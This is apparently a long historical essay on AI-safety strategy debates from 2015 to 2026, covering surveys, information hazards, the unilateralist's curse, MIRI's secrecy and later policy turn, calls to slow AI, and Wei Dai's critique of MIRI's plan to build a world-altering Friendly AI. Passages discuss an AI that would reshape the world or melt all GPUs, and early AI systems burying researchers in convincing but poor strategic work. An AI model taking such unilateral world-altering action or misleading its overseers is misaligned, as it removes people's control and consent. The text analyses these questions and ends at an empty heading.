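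The record supports Max's pessimism from 2019, but less strongly than it seems to, because Karnofsky was counting revolutions that would replace a whole cause, and a consideration can be crucial without doing that. The comparison with a person in danger is also limited, since someone escaping a burning building needs to know whether a door leads to the basement. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to put off questions about electrons, but not the question of whether a plan to prevent an AI disaster might cause one. He recognises this in his own list, which includes several questions about whether something would help or harm.

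Karnofsky was more optimistic than Flynn about finding suitable people. He thought a talented person with no background in AI could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. He proposed a series of short tests. A person would first try to imagine working on a question for a day, then read enough to begin, then see whether they could do two solid hours of work on it in a free day. Only those who passed would need to find a free month. He expected most people to drop out early and thought this was fine because they would have lost little. The tests can show whether someone is able to keep working on a vague question but not whether their answers are right, so he suggested getting feedback from others in the community.

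### Asking the experts

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, tried to collect existing opinions in a survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Max Räuker and Michael Aird published the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* in March 2023. They had written to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 (47 percent) replied.

The survey defined an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. An example from global health would be "develop better or cheaper malaria vaccines". Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 such goals in AI governance, and suggested goals the survey had missed. They also described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of transformative AI, and estimated when it would come and how likely it was to cause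 an existential catastrophe.

The published announcement doesn't give the ratings of the 53 goals, so it doesn't show where respondents disagreed about whether a goal would do good or harm. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder, with a policy on how readers may share them. People first had to request access, but later anyone with the link could open the folder, partly because Michael Aird had changed his view of the risks and benefits and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual readers.

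The answers date from October and November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought AI to the attention of the general public and many politicians. They show what one community thought at that time. A goal that looked hopeless then may have become practical, and a small group can no longer decide to withhold publicity about AI.

A later GovAI survey, *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society a narrower question: what should companies building very advanced AI do? The experts overwhelmingly supported assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit it. People can agree on such precautions while disagreeing about whether AI should arrive sooner or which country should lead. The agreement is therefore useful to a company's safety team but settles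 few of the questions that troubled Open Philanthropy.

Some people doubted that surveys were the right method. One critic on LessWrong thought there was valuable work to do on choosing intermediate goals, but that it would consist of reasoning carefully backwards from the final goal, such as human survival, to the necessary steps. Averaging intuitions can't produce an argument that none of the respondents has thought of. But long chains of reasoning had led able people to opposite conclusions about growth and emulation, and a survey at least shows whether a strategist's certainty is unusual.

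Others thought the field already spent too long on such questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with people in AI safety about their overall picture of the problem. A handful of them disagreed with the project's aim because they thought people in the field typically spend too much time on theories of how their work will help. The interviews were informal and the sample was not representative, so they don't show how common this complaint was.

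### Leaving questions for later

By 2026 some strategists were asking which questions humans needed to answer at all. According to *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt had held a retreat session on which answers people would need in the near future. *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), where "punt" means leave for later, turned this into a rule for choosing research.

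The argument starts from a shortage of time and researchers. At some point AI systems will probably be able to do much of the strategic analysis. If they can soon do a hundred times as much as people do today, most of human strategists' current work on questions about the distant future will hardly matter. The exceptions are work on questions people need answered before then, and work that makes the AI help arrive sooner or improves it.

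The essay defines the early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches a hundred times its present level. It roughly estimates that the period will last five years, with a range from 1.5 to 15. It recommends postponing questions that belong mainly to a later period unless someone can give a reason to study them now, beyond their being important or little studied.

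| Subject | Worth studying now | Better left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| AI safety | Making early systems safe enough to trust with harder tasks | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world like today's |
| Seizures of power | Nearer-term coups and concentrations of power | Coups that only very strong AI would make possible |
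| Welfare of AI systems | Which early decisions might be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond to different AI self-reports |
| Space | Some scoping and basic concepts | How to divide up galaxies |

The essay recommends doing a little work even on questions that seem better left for later, in case that judgement is wrong. It also supports work on basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it can invent good new ones, so better concepts could make its early work more useful.

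This rule is in tension with the history of crucial considerations. *Astronomical Waste* was about the very distant future, which the rule would seem to leave for later, yet its case for putting safety ahead of speed was relevant immediately. The essay that proposes the rule allows for looking ahead to find out what would leave the world in a good position. But it expresses scepticism about reasoning backwards from the very distant future, and someone who follows it strictly might postpone the next argument like *Astronomical Waste*.

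One commenter agreed with the essay's basic point but thought it was overstated. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, human work on it now loses about half its value. That is often too little to change which question to work on, since one that would otherwise be worth three times as much as its rival is still worth one and a half times as much. At a 90 percent chance, the same question loses about nine tenths of its value and is worth only about a third as much as its rival.

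The commenter then applied this to the whole field. If each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value, a question with a 50 percent chance of being overtaken by AI should get half as much work as an equally important question with no such chance. One with a 90 percent chance should get a tenth as much, which is still considerably more than a token effort.

A co-author of the essay agreed with the mathematics but disputed the inputs. He thought 90 percent was often reasonable, since a technological singularity would bring enormous progress in many fields and make some tasks very easy. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. The commenter thought such confidence was seldom justified, because a company might keep its best systems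 to itself, the answers might be needed early to win people over, or AI might become good at engineering well before it became good at philosophy.

The author also pointed out that work on a late question is useful only if AI help fails to arrive in time, so researchers should ask how much influence they would have in that case. They might do more good by making sure that the help arrives. He was unsure which kind of work would give people more influence.

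Other readers gave reasons to start early that have little to do with who can think best. One thought that doing some of the postponable research would teach people what good work looks like, which they would need to know before handing the research to machines. The same reader wanted research on the welfare of AI systems to begin now, to keep bad norms from becoming permanent. Another pointed out that preparation takes time even when the thinking is quick. Even an excellent plan for detecting engineered diseases is of little use if nobody has built the monitoring system, and a political coalition can take years to form.

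The plan also depends on people being able to recognise good strategic advice. The essay warns that early AI systems might bury researchers in convincing but poor work. This is a serious danger in a field where people can rarely test a conclusion.

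## Secrecy, publicity and slowing AI down, 2015 to 2026

People who wanted to settle the large strategic questions before acting still had to decide what to say in the meantime. Research groups had to decide whether to publish their results, and people who believed that AI could kill everyone had to decide whether to tell the public. Two ideas from FHI gave them reasons to hold back. One was that true information can do harm once it spreads, and the other was that a single person can easily release it.

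### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom catalogued the ways that spreading true information can do harm. The idea goes back at least to his 2009 draft of the paper, so it was already in circulation when Muehlhauser used the term in 2012.

Information can be hazardous as detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or as a general idea. A capable physicist who hears that splitting atoms could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Bostrom also described an attention hazard, which can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which is best, so defenders who keep discussing the weakness that worries them most can help that person narrow the search.

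Bostrom applied this to his own field and thought it possible that studying existential risk would do more harm than good, because anyone who has a good idea will be tempted to share it. He liked to believe that such research reduces risk on balance, but he gave no evidence for this.

He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist, because the benefits of knowledge are so large, so he didn't conclude that people should keep more secrets. Clumsy attempts at suppression also attract attention, and a researcher who is worried about a subject can put less effort into it instead. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who had argued that people with access to secrets use them to gain status and power. Outsiders often have good reason to be sceptical when insiders say their work must be kept secret.

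### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nearly everyone in a group agrees that a discovery is too dangerous to publish, one member can still publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it quiet, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. He has judged the risks and benefits differently from his colleagues, and is neither selfish nor malicious. The argument goes back at least to a 2013 FHI working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse*.

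Suppose that *N* people could each carry out a harmful act, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten people each have a 10 percent chance of error, the chance that the group does the harmful thing is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

In the paper's model, each person's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the act is good. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. When the act is good, somebody will almost certainly do it, so letting each person decide alone does little damage.

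A person who understands this should ask what is likely to be true if they are the most optimistic member of the group. In one version of the model, someone who knows that three others could also act should do so only if the act looks at least 1 unit better than doing nothing. Bostrom and colleagues also suggested sharing evidence, or accepting a majority vote even while disagreeing with it. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action. As a real case, they cited the American microbiologists who in 1974 stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The microbiologists agreed on guidelines the following February at a conference in Asilomar, California.

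The 65 percent figure assumes that the ten people make mistakes independently. If they have all read the same arguments and always make the same mistakes, the chance falls back to 10 percent. Real groups are somewhere in between, and a vote does little to prevent a mistake that everyone shares.

The curse can also work in reverse. If ten reviewers must all approve a useful paper, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 65 percent of the time. So a rule that lets anyone veto publication leads a group to publish too little.

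Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history doesn't clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Much of what people now call progress also began with someone who ignored their peers. This may be because people remember the successes better than the failures, or because past societies were so deferential that a little extra defiance helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, cites the concession about history in favour of acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent.

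The historical record is reassuring only about acts whose failures people can survive. A society can tolerate many foolish mavericks if another turns out to be Galileo, but not if a single maverick's mistake would kill everyone. No past case shows how often such mistakes happen.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its new results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody specifically decided to release them, a policy that its *2018 Update* (2018) called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI had begun a new research programme the year before, and it described much of its work as deconfusion, which meant trying to make vague concepts such as "optimisation" precise enough to reason about.

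MIRI used two comparisons to explain why such work might be dangerous. One was interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that gives a lower and an upper bound for every result. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like this, it should spread them as widely as possible. The other was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of methods for recognising a cat in a photograph, though it isn't enough to do this by itself. If MIRI's ideas were like that, publishing them might speed up AI in ways nobody could foresee for five or ten years.

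Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a result does 1 unit of good if it is like interval arithmetic and 5 units of harm if it is like probability theory. If the chance of the harmful kind is 10 percent, publishing has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected value is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Publishing does more harm than good on average once the chance exceeds about 17 percent, and MIRI thought such chances were very hard to judge in advance.

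The danger also depended on how soon powerful AI would arrive. If deep learning, the dominant way to train AI, was already close to producing it, a new theory would have little time to affect the outcome. But MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and the organisation didn't want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI came soon.

Several of MIRI's reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger. Its researchers noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time. MIRI compared its unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, whose hundreds of pages on electromagnetism were far less useful to other scientists than the few equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

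This last reason is somewhat at odds with the fear of speeding up AI, because people can't speed up AI with an idea they can't use. MIRI could reply that a finished theory would be usable, and that the policy gave MIRI time to decide who should see it.

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers, raising money and getting useful criticism would be harder, and MIRI would give less help to people working on the same problems elsewhere. Critics added that talented groups have spent years in isolation on work that led nowhere, that hiding the best research could make the whole field look unproductive, and that people who claim to have dangerous private knowledge can exaggerate it without anyone finding out. A defender of MIRI answered that few outsiders had checked its work when it was open. However, those few included Dai, Christiano and Armstrong, and a small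 organisation can learn a lot from three good critics.

MIRI's secrecy still drew criticism after the research had ended. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* thought that withholding most of its work was a poor way for MIRI to seek large sums from the public, and asked for a list of outputs and budgets. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared accelerating AI. He accepted that donors who wanted a clearly defined product should give MIRI less.

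### What the secret research produced

Two years after it introduced the policy, MIRI gave up on the main project behind it, a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and wouldn't depend on deep learning methods. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind the research was wrong. He didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause.

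MIRI published some other research during this period, including a new mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings. But the MIRI employee who answered questions about the 2025 fundraiser said that one large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had produced essentially nothing, though he still thought it had been the right bet.

MIRI had expected secrecy to speed up its research considerably, but Soares gave slow progress as part of the reason for stopping. The project's failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since nobody ran an open version for comparison. Still, publishing was probably less dangerous than MIRI had feared. MIRI had been looking for a route other than deep learning, and had reasoned in 2018 that its theories would matter less to AI developers if deep learning produced far more capable systems, which it then did.

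Dai's 2013 objection looks stronger in retrospect. He had warned that outsiders can't check private analysis. They also can't help explain why it failed. Soares offered three possible explanations, and anyone choosing among them would need to see the work.

### Did the warnings help to build AI?

Public warnings create a different hazard. When people hear that machines may soon become far more intelligent than humans, and that whoever builds the first one could shape the future of the world, some will want to build it themselves, including people who accept the warning and believe they would be more careful than others.

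Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Through the event they met Peter Thiel, who had donated to the institute and became one of DeepMind's first backers. General AI was an unfashionable goal at the time, so few other investors would have considered funding the company.

Bostrom's work is linked to OpenAI largely through his book *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman recommended it early the next year. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if somebody other than Google did it first. This reasoning matches the third step of Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder. Musk and Altman launched OpenAI with others that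 December, and the email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was a prominent opponent of OpenAI's work, so Altman may have exaggerated his overall influence, but the specific links he named are plausible.

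The counterargument is that the same warnings created the field of AI safety. In 2018 MIRI counted four dedicated teams working on the technical problems of alignment, which were its own and one each at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind. The last two were inside companies that the warnings had probably helped to start. MIRI also credited *Superintelligence* with sparing newcomers years of muddled argument. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Without the early warnings, companies might have built the same technology a few years later with less idea of what could go wrong.

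Which effect was larger depends on what would have happened otherwise. Deep learning began to produce striking results in 2012, and large companies would surely have invested in it whatever anyone wrote about superintelligence, which reduces the harm the warnings could have done. But a company's founders can speed up AI more than a few extra researchers could, because they hire thousands of others and give competitors a reason to hurry. Nobody can measure either effect, but suppose the warnings brought powerful AI forward by three years, and each lost year of preparation lowered the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. The safety field would then have to raise that chance by more than three points for the warnings to have done more good than harm.

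The balance has probably changed. In 2010 a warning could give an investor an idea he might not have come across elsewhere. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hardly any investor still needed to be told about AI, but most voters and officials had heard little about the risk of extinction. One can therefore consistently think that publicity did harm in 2010 and good in 2023. Publicity could still do harm if a government hears about the technology's power and ignores the rest of the warning.

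### Why slowing AI looked pointless or harmful

By 2014 Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought slightly slower progress in AI would be better, but neither campaigned for it. One objection was that a pause would let unused computing power build up. If chips gave twice as much computing power for the same money every two years, then after a four-year pause developers could use four times as much without spending more. They might then make one large leap instead of a series of smaller steps, each of which they would have had time to study.

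This is a good reason to design a pause carefully. Limits on chips or data centres would make the leap smaller, and four years of safety research might make it less dangerous. The objection is strongest against a short pause that stops only the training of new systems, during which nobody learns much about safety.

Another objection was that careful developers would slow down and careless ones would take the lead. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first, with a 20 percent risk of disaster if it does. If it slows down, its chance of being first falls to 40 percent, but its risk falls to 10 percent. Its rival's risk is 30 percent either way. The total risk is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 percent if the careful laboratory hurries, and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 percent if it slows down. Slowing down therefore helps a little, but it would make disaster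 more likely if the rival's risk were above 40 percent. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the rival will feel less pressure and slow down as well.

In his 2011 paper, Bostrom noted that a country with a large lead in weapons is sometimes better off slowing down. Its secrets may leak faster as its lead grows, so new inventions soon strengthen its enemies too. He suggested that such a country might want the slowest progress that still keeps it safely ahead. An AI developer with a large lead could do the same, but a lead of only a few weeks leaves much less room to slow down.

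A third objection, taken from the last step of the nanotechnology ladder, was that open opposition would alienate AI researchers, who would have to put any safety measures into practice.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace challenged these attitudes in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea properly, although they were willing to consider much stranger plans. She argued that if somebody is building a machine that may kill everyone, an obvious response is to try to persuade them not to.

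Grace pointed out that people often hold back from technologies that look valuable. Scientists have not cloned human beings, although doing so might have brought fame or profit, and societies have held back geoengineering and much medical research. She also thought critics pictured slowing down in needlessly extreme forms, such as sabotage or a world government. People can take smaller steps, such as choosing a different job, moving their funding elsewhere or agreeing on what to publish.

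She also disputed the usual picture of an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other side does. But if the winner is likely to die along with everyone else, even a selfish competitor has a reason to hold back. She made a similar point about AI researchers, who don't want to die either. Asking them to be careful can be cooperative, and treating them as if they could never agree may create the conflict it is meant to avoid.

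This is a convincing reply to the claim that a race is inevitable, but it depends on what the competitors believe. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent, and expects a hostile country to dominate the world if it wins, may still think racing is worth it. Developers' opinions are also unrepresentative. Bostrom and colleagues had noted that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who thought it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone is unlikely to spend years building a company to make it. Developers' views therefore probably understate the case for slowing down, which gives outsiders a reason to take the argument to governments and the public rather than rely on developers to agree.

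### MIRI turns to governments and the public

Three months after Grace's essay, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, which companies use to create their most capable systems. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023 and would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or impose a ban later.

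MIRI gave two main reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because of its own failure and partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It was also surprised by how seriously people outside the field took the danger. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and at a meeting in the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

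Much of this was a change in priorities. In 2018 MIRI had considered well-aimed outreach highly valuable, but had left it to others because it thought its own strength lay in research. It still expected its policy work to fail, but it now put outreach first because every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to succeed. People also questioned the older, widely shared view that alarming governments and the public would probably do more harm than good. The fear was that governments might pass bad laws that were hard to repeal, alienate researchers or decide to join the race.

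The evidence from 2023 bears on only part of that judgement. It shows that many people could hear the warning without laughing at it or panicking, and that some leading AI researchers would repeat it, but not that officials would write good laws or that governments would give up a military advantage. MIRI could answer, as Soares had in 2015, that someone who expects almost every other path to end in extinction has little to lose from a policy that might fail.

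Some people who shared MIRI's fears disagreed with the change. One person at MIRI dissented on record, arguing that the organisation should keep a substantial focus on research, especially research that regulators could use to decide what to measure. An outside commenter predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. If that happened, the new strategy would do harm despite its good aim.

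Yudkowsky and Soares had also come to think that people shouldn't try to align a superintelligence at their present level of ability. They preferred to enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Dai had proposed something similar in 2011, when Yudkowsky's published view was that work on AI should come first.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to general readers in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die, and they call on governments to agree to prevent it. The argument is meant to apply to careful developers as well as careless ones. If it is correct, winning the race is pointless, and the objection about less careful rivals is much weaker.

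The comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* include a long dispute about the book. A critic quoted Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* magazine, which found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent. Collier pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined AI that programmers wrote by hand. Companies now train AI on huge amounts of human writing, which she thought might give it something of human values, yet the authors had reached the same conclusion as before.

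Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI, answered that the method had never been central to the argument. He thought the "crucial considerations" were how powerful the system was and how precisely people could specify its real goals. He also thought modern methods made matters worse, because developers grow these systems without understanding them the way a programmer understands a handwritten program.

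Another commenter thought that Sabien was defending a weaker claim than the one in the title. A superintelligence may be very hard to make safe and still not kill everyone, since it might bargain with people or have no aims of its own. The commenter argued that MIRI would have to discuss how actual systems work to rule out such possibilities. This seems fair, because an argument that applies to every possible design can support a general fear, but the near certainty in the title needs evidence about the designs that companies are likely to use.

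A MIRI employee called the book a clear success. That may be right if the goal was to bring the argument to more people, but it will take longer to learn whether the book has made an international agreement more likely.

### The question of pace in 2026

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the question he had discussed in *Astronomical Waste*, this time from the point of view of people already alive. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something and a superintelligence might cure ageing. Under many assumptions, he found it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warned that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

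The change of viewpoint makes delay much harder to justify. A little under 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of going well, and almost all its value to a living person comes from a much longer life, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 0.6 percentage points. In the earlier illustration from *Astronomical Waste*, which counted all possible future people, ten years of delay needed an improvement of only about five in a billion. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they answer the question for different groups of people. But anyone judging whether slowing AI is good has to decide whose interests count before estimating any risks.

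Leaders of the industry also took up the subject that year. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace progress and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to the news site ETV Bharat, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

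Amodei's essay weakens the fear that talk of slowing down would turn AI researchers into enemies, since the heads of two leading companies had now endorsed slowing down. It does not address unused computing power, which would still build up during a pause that left chip production alone. Its effect on the concern about less careful rivals is mixed. A company is more likely to hold back if it can tell whether its competitors are doing the same, and independent evaluators could help it find out. But a company can agree to admit evaluators without agreeing to slow down, and admitting them falls far short of the enforced international halt that MIRI wants. If a slowdown works only when every leading developer joins it, a single company or country that judges the danger differently can make it fail.

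## Looking back on the plan to build Friendly AI, 2025

MIRI now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but for more than a decade it expected to build one itself or help a like-minded project do so. In 2025 Wei Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that this was a bad plan and that people had good enough reasons to reject it at the time. If he is right, people who spent years looking for considerations that could overturn a strategy failed to act on several that applied to their own.

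### What the plan was

Yudkowsky described the plan in a video that went online in 2011. As a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it. The institute's basic reasoning was "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us," but it also wanted other people to work on the problem.

In early 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser compromised on a softer mission statement. MIRI now existed to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact. It would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". At the October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy recorded, Yudkowsky said the work didn't have to happen in MIRI's basement, as long as whoever did it showed what he considered a reasonable level of concern.

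At the time they had in mind what people later called a sovereign AI. It would improve itself until no rival could compete, then reshape the world according to what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Around 2015 or 2016 MIRI turned to the idea of a task AI, a more limited system that would do one large job, such as preventing anyone else from creating a hostile superintelligence. Dai's post is about the sovereign AI, though he thinks most of his objections apply to the task AI too.

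Dai originally wrote that MIRI had planned to build an AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent time with MIRI's researchers every week for about ten years, and the strategy he knew was to make progress on alignment, build a public field around it and help key decision-makers think more clearly. He also saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever is about to build a very powerful AI on how to use it. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions there about using AI to melt all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI systems, but she didn't know how much of this MIRI expected to do itself.

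Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering". He guessed that MIRI's staff had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to build something and the most influential. The disagreement is mostly about the years after 2013. For the earlier period, the video is good evidence that the institute seriously meant to build a Friendly AI, although it never came close to building one.

### Dai's case against the plan

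Dai found five objections to the plan that would hold even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai looked for such objections because a defender could say that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy.

Dai began with philosophy. A machine that acts for the whole species needs some answer to metaethical questions, such as what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, and Dai thought MIRI would have relied on its own. In *Please Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* he borrowed a rule from cryptography, where experts warn programmers not to "roll their own" encryption. People may invent new methods, but they shouldn't use them for anything important until many others have examined them and agreed that they are probably secure. According to Dai, Yudkowsky claimed to have solved metaethics and was prepared to tackle all the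 philosophical problems of Friendly AI himself. Dai had asked him how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

Yudkowsky had dealt with part of this worry in 2008, when he insisted in *What I Think, If Not Why* that programmers should not give a Friendly AI their own values. It should instead find what has the most coherent support among the values that people across the whole species would hold on reflection. This guards against a team favouring its own tastes, but somebody still has to decide how the machine should idealise people's values and what it should do when they conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that the design depends on eight such decisions and the team has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right. It would then get all eight right only 43 percent of the time.

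One reader asked why anyone should defer to professional philosophers, since bad incentives might have kept their field from making progress. But the same reader pointed out that being confident that almost everyone is wrong is different from being confident that one's own answer is right. A team that launches a sovereign AI needs to be confident in its own answer.

Dai next objected that some safety problems are "illegible", meaning so hard to see or explain that the people deciding whether to launch may not take them into account. He thought a small team was unlikely to find all such problems and make them clear in time. Even if the design had no hidden flaws, the team couldn't have been sure enough of this to justify switching it on. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which would make the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless.

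This difficulty remains even if the problem is easy, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a design has a fatal flaw, and the team's checks would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time. If the checks find nothing, the chance of a flaw is still 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, the checks would have to catch about 99 percent of fatal flaws. The team can't easily know how good its checks are, because it has never built a superintelligence.

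The remaining objections apply even to a team with a sound design. At some point, a successful project would give a small group the power to alter or destroy the world. Most people wouldn't have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about the plan, so MIRI would have had to impose the risk on them without their consent. Dai compared this with a public statement that nobody should build superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support. He also thought the plan had predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and had made it much harder for people calling for a pause to attract attention and money.

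### Would any other project have been better?

In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the most detailed reply, which he described as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He pointed out that Dai had treated two decisions as one: whether to try to build a Friendly AI, and whether to tell people about superintelligence and its dangers. MIRI could have done either without the other.

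Dai's evidence about DeepMind was that Shane Legg had encountered the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. Byrnes noted that neither event depended on MIRI trying to build anything. He doubted that Demis Hassabis had started DeepMind out of fear that MIRI would build powerful AI first. He thought Hassabis more likely expected MIRI to fail to build it at all, since DeepMind's technical approach was very different. Byrnes had mixed feelings about the publicity, but noted that Dai himself had recommended in 2004 that the institute do more to highlight the dangers of unsafe AI.

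This is a strong reply in DeepMind's case. The plan may still have encouraged a race by example, because when a group warns of a danger and then offers to build the dangerous thing carefully, it invites others to make the same offer. Altman used similar reasoning in his 2015 email to Musk, but that doesn't show that he got it from MIRI. There is even less evidence that the plan drowned out calls for a pause. The post contains no examples of this, and a reader asked Dai for some.

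Byrnes also thought that listing a plan's faults couldn't show it was the wrong choice. As he understood it, the argument for building a Friendly AI had always been that it was a very bad plan but every other plan was worse. A reader had defended the institute similarly in a discussion of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, arguing that even a dedicated team might fail, but not trying would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly AI.

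Byrnes expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually. In his view, even an international project modelled on CERN would rely on its own metaethics, ignore problems that are hard to see, put its leaders in a position to seize power, and endanger people who hadn't agreed to it. If it paused to wait for everyone's consent, someone else would build superintelligence first. He thought such a project would follow a more ethical procedure than the MIRI of 2010 building superintelligence itself, but would probably turn out much worse.

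If Byrnes is right about this, the effect on the race becomes Dai's most important objection. Suppose the risk of disaster is 80 percent if MIRI builds superintelligence first and 90 percent if anyone else does. If MIRI has a 5 percent chance of being first, its attempt lowers the total risk from 90 to 89.5 percent. But if the attempt also makes the others hurry, raising their risk to 91 percent, the total is about 90.5 percent and the attempt does more harm than good. It can do this harm without coming close to success. MIRI never built a superintelligence, so the plan's effect on the race is the only one of the five harms that could have happened.

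### Smarter people as the alternative

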